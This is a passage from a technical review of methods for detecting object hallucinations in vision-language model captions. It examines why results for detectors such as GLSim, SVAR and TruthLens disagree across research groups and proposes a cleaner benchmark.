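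The formula may differ too. Park and Li's global score compares vectors from two different layers, but in the formula in *VisER*'s appendix, both vectors come from the object word's layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the two layers are adjacent (32 and 31), so the change should matter little, and *VisER*'s result there agrees with those of the other papers. The change could matter more when the best layers are far apart, as on Gemma-4-E4B-it, where Chen and colleagues chose layers 42 and 33. Nobody has tested whether this explains any of the gaps.

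Sample size could explain the small differences but probably not the large ones. *VisER* uses 500 images in its main tests instead of 5,000. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, that gave 416 hallucinated and 1,510 real mentions, so an AUROC near 84% has a standard error of about one point. GLSim's 1.6-point lead over PAS in that test could be luck. The paper doesn't list the counts for InternVL3-8B, but even with only 80 hallucinated mentions, the standard error would be about three points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain GLSim's ten-point loss to Contextual Lens on that model.

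GLSim's most reproducible result also depends on how the model picks its words. Most of these tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. When *VisER* switched LLaVA-1.5-7B to beam search with two beams, GLSim's AUROC fell from 84.1% to 76.5%, while PAS's fell only from 82.5% to 82.3%. Random sampling left GLSim at about 84%. The paper doesn't explain the drop under beam search.

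### Whether adding still beats the better half

GLSim could lose to SVAR on Qwen3-VL-8B even if its combined score beat both its global and local scores by four points, so the loss doesn't show that combining them no longer helps. Testing that requires separate results for each score, and no paper in the table gives both for a newer model. Of the two, Lai and colleagues report only the local score, which reached 65.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 7.9 points below the full GLSim score. The global score clearly helped there, but whether the local score added anything to the global one is unknown.

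Their own detector, Instruction Lens Score, gives better evidence because they published results for each of its two parts on five models. Both parts contain a multiplier taken from the prompt tokens, so comparing them is not a clean test of global against local evidence.

| Model | COCO, better part | COCO, sum | Objects365, better part | Objects365, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.3% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
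| InstructBLIP-7B | 83.1% | 85.5% | 75.7% | 76.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 72.4% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 81.7% | 82.4% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 74.3% | 77.4% |

The sum came first in all ten comparisons, and its gain is not obviously smaller on the newer models. The gain is small everywhere, at 0.5 to 3.2 points. In six of the ten comparisons, it is smaller than the standard deviation of the full score across three random seeds. This test is somewhat too strict, because each seed draws a new set of images and an easy set probably raises both scores together.

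Instruction Lens Score and VisER also clearly outperform single signals on newer models in their own papers. Instruction Lens Score beat SVAR by 5.7 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, and VisER beat Contextual Lens by 5.4 points on InternVL3-8B. However, GLSim had similar leads on newer models in Park and Li's tests and lost them when another group ran it. The other papers don't include Instruction Lens Score or VisER as baselines, so no other group has yet tested their leads.

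Another way to see what happens as hallucinations become rarer is to train an old model further. Lai and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA that other researchers had trained on feedback to better match human preferences. On LLaVA-RLHF, GLSim reached 83.7% and Internal Confidence 71.2%, a lead of 12.5 points for GLSim. On LLaVA-RLAIF-V, where only 6.7% of the object words were hallucinated, GLSim reached 72.4% and Internal Confidence 67.8%, a lead of 4.6 points.

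Lai and colleagues suggest that the training had already removed the easy cases. If newer models mostly make the kinds of mistakes that remained in LLaVA-RLAIF-V, even an unchanged detector should score lower on them.

Chen and colleagues repeated their learned combinations on two even newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. Adding Internal Confidence, NLL and entropy to Contextual Lens and GLSim helped little on these models, although it had clearly helped on LLaVA-1.5-13B.

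### TruthLens

Hand-made scores may do worse on newer models because they capture the evidence poorly, not because the evidence is gone. Wu and colleagues tested this on three VLMs by fitting a linear classifier to the last layer's hidden vectors at object words, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. The classifier separated real from hallucinated objects well, but the words' probabilities did not. The separation grew mostly in the middle layers, where earlier studies found that the model combines image and text.

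Their detector, TruthLens, trains the VLM to express this difference in its own output. The researchers pick a special token that the model almost never writes, such as a placeholder for unknown words. At each object word they read the token's log probability and add a constant:

S(o) = log p(special token | image, instruction, prefix) + 28

Training pushes 0.1 × S(o) towards 1 for real objects and towards 0 for hallucinated ones. The special token's log probability should then be about −18 at a real object and −28 at a hallucinated one. The model still almost never generates the token, because these probabilities are about 15 in a billion and less than one in a trillion. A second training term penalises changes to the model's other predictions. Hallucinated objects are rarer, so the method also gives each of them more weight. This weighting raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 85.7% to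 91.5%.

Wu and colleagues trained TruthLens on 4,000 COCO images with eight captions each. On COCO, it reached 90.6% to 93.1% across five VLMs. GLSim was the best untrained detector on all five, at 74.1% to 85.0%. TruthLens led GLSim by six or seven points on the two LLaVA-1.5 models and by 15 to 17 points on the three newer ones. The newer models' hidden vectors therefore seem to contain plenty of evidence about hallucination that GLSim's two similarities don't capture.

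Some of that lead is specific to COCO. Without further training, TruthLens scored 71.5% to 82.1% on Objects365, 5.3 to 9.6 points above the best untrained detector. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC fell by 20 points from COCO to Objects365. Wu and colleagues did not compare TruthLens with a position baseline, so it may also have learned word position or patterns in COCO's labels.

In a practical test, LLaVA-1.5-7B revised 5,000 of its captions after TruthLens had flagged suspect words, using a threshold that accepted 95% of real objects. The hallucinated share of object mentions fell from 14.8% to 12.2%, and the share of captions with any hallucination fell from 49.4% to 43.8%. The revised captions named almost as many real objects as before. These improvements are modest for a detector with an AUROC above 90%, partly because such a strict threshold misses many hallucinations and partly because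 LLaVA doesn't always revise well.

### Questions instead of captions

Three benchmarks test whether the same detectors can tell right answers to questions from wrong ones. POPE's questions are about whether objects are present, CLEVR's are about the colour, material and position of simple objects, and SpatialMQA's are about the relative positions of objects. The table shows AUROCs for one older and one newer model on each benchmark.

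| Test | Model | GLSim | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.1% | 64.3% (NLL) |
| POPE, Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.2% | 73.5% (entropy) |
| CLEVR, Lai and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.3% | 51.9% (entropy) |
| CLEVR, Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 73.0% (SVAR) |
| CLEVR, Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 57.2% (Contextual Lens) |
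| CLEVR, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.7% | 88.7% (NLL) |
| SpatialMQA, Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.3% | 62.4% (NLL) |
| SpatialMQA, Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5% | 64.8% (Contextual Lens) |

In these four tests, each run on five models, GLSim beat all the single signals in eight of the 20 cases. This is not surprising, because GLSim was designed to match an object's name with its picture, and an answer such as "yes" or "left" doesn't name an object that an image patch could show. On stronger models, the plain probability of the answer is often a better guide.

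Combining signals added very little on POPE even for Instruction Lens Score, which did much better there than GLSim. The context-consistency part of Instruction Lens Score alone beat the full score in five of 15 combinations of model and question set, and the full score was only 0.2 points ahead on average. The local part scored between 51% and 70%, and including a score that weak can easily make a weighted sum worse.

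TruthLens was trained separately for each of the two benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, and it came first on both. On SpatialMQA, it reached 76.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 11 points above the best untrained detector, but with LLaVA-NeXT-13B it was only half a point above GLSim. The five VLMs answered 30% to 37% of SpatialMQA's questions correctly, so there were many errors to train on.

CLEVR has the opposite problem on newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B answered about 98% of the questions correctly, leaving only about 100 wrong answers among 5,000, so the results are unstable. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, NLL had an AUROC of 63.9% in Lai and colleagues' test and 89.4% in Wu and colleagues'. The two tests must have differed in the questions, the prompt or how answers were marked. A lead of a few points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better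 than another.

### Errors in the labels

All the COCO tests in this section use CHAIR labels, which cover only COCO's 80 object categories, so they ignore other hallucinated objects, such as lamps or curtains. *VisER* acknowledges this limit. Nguyen and colleagues' GPT-4o labels also cover objects outside those categories, but can mark real objects as hallucinated.

Chen and colleagues describe several other errors caused by matching words regardless of context. If a caption repeats the slogan on a T-shirt and the slogan contains "cat", the method records a hallucinated cat. If a picture shows one person and the caption describes two, both count as real, because the method only checks whether the image contains a person. The confusion over the colour orange arose mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B.

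Finding the right word to score is also difficult. A program that looks for the first match of "table" may stop at "tablecloth" and score the wrong token. Chen and colleagues added checks for this but warn that some false matches probably remain. Their main conclusions did not change when they repeated the analysis with "orange" included and with labels that take more account of context.

A little arithmetic shows why such errors matter more on newer models. Suppose a share e of the mentions labelled hallucinated are in fact real, and a detector scores them like any other real mention. It can only guess at those, so

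measured AUROC = (1 − e) × true AUROC + e × 50%

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 85%, and the labeling method wrongly marks 20 real objects as hallucinated in every 1,000 mentions. If 220 of an older model's mentions are marked as hallucinated, then e, the share of those labels that are wrong, is 9% and the measured AUROC is 82%. If only 80 of a newer model's mentions are marked, e is 25% and the measured AUROC is 76%. The measured AUROC is six points lower on the newer model even though the detector's true AUROC is the same.

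Errors of this kind pull every detector's score towards 50% by the same proportion, so they can narrow the gap between GLSim and SVAR but cannot reverse their order. Only errors that favour one detector could reverse it. For example, if the wrongly labelled words tend to come late in the caption, they would favour a detector that relies on position.

The groups roughly agree on how often LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates on COCO, but not on Qwen3-VL-8B. Lai and colleagues report that 10.7% of its mentions were hallucinated, while Chen and colleagues report 20.8%, even after dropping "orange". The prompts differed slightly, and Lai and colleagues' rate may include repeated mentions, which would lower it because they are mostly real. Random labelling errors are not a good explanation for the gap. If they made up half of Chen and colleagues' hallucinations, every detector should have done worse in their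 test, but five of the six shared detectors did better. The two groups may have been testing quite different sets of mentions from the same model.

### Positive classes and base rates

The choice of positive class, which explains the gap between Park and Li's AUPR of 94.2% and Chen and colleagues' 60.7%, also affects comparisons between models. When real mentions count as positive, AUPR hides how much worse GLSim does on newer models. In Lai and colleagues' tests, which use this labeling, GLSim's AUROC fell from 83.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 73.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B, but its AUPR barely moved, from 93.8% to 93.4%. Guessing would have given an AUPR of about 78% on the first model and 89% on the second, and this higher baseline offset GLSim's weaker detection.

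A detector is meant to find hallucinations, so AUPR is better computed with hallucinated mentions as the positive class. By that measure, GLSim's score in Chen and colleagues' tests fell from 60.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 30.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 20.8%.

A user can't tell from either measure how many warnings will be right, because that depends on the base rate, the share of mentions that are hallucinated. The table shows the results for 1,000 mentions if a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of real objects.

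| Hallucinated mentions | Hallucinations flagged | Real objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (22%) | 176 | 156 | 53% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 67 (6.7%) | 54 | 187 | 22% |

At the rate Lai and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B, about half of the warnings would be correct. At their rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, more than two thirds would be false, so deleting every flagged word would remove more than twice as many real objects as hallucinated ones. Even these estimates are optimistic, because if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector has an AUROC of 88%, which is higher than any GLSim result in the first table.

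The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how much GLSim's gain would help a user. Suppose the gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 79.3% to 83.7%, carried over in full to a model with a 10% base rate. If the user accepts false alarms on 20% of real objects, the global score catches 62% of hallucinations and the sum catches 71%, but precision rises only from 26% to 28%. A user who wants half of the warnings to be right needs a much stricter threshold, at which the global score catches about 19% of hallucinations and the sum about 36%. A four-point gain could therefore matter more on newer models than on older ones, if it exists there. The 19% and 36% figures depend on the extreme ends of the bell curves, where real scores may well follow a different pattern.

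### A test that would settle the question

The existing results disagree mainly because each group chose its own captions, labels, settings and baselines. A better test would start with a fixed set of captions. Three or four newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, would each describe the same images once with greedy decoding and once with beam search. People would then check each object mention against the image, judging whether the caption claims the object is there and whether it is. These labels would cover objects outside COCO's list and exclude mentions that are only slogans or colours.

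The work is manageable. If 10% of mentions are hallucinated, the AUROC is about 80%, and mentions are treated as independent, about 520 hallucinated mentions would reduce the standard error to one point. That means roughly 5,200 mentions per model, or about 1,400 images at LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of 3.8 mentions per image. The estimated difference between two detectors tested on the same mentions would usually be more precise still, because a hard set of images lowers both scores.

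The researchers would tune every detector on the same 500 labelled images, try the same number of settings for each, and test on separate images. They would report GLSim's global score, its local score and their sum, each with its own best layers, alongside SVAR, PAS and word position. They would also publish the score for each mention so others could recompute the results with a different weight or check them at matched positions in the caption.

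If the sum beat the better of its two component scores by about four points on most of the newer models, the gain from combining would be real and general, even if SVAR scored highest. Combining SVAR with a local score would then be the natural next step. If the sum beat its better component only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gain would be specific to that model. If GLSim's AUROC on Qwen3-VL-8B still differed by eight points between two research groups using the same captions, labels and settings, at least one group's code would be wrong.
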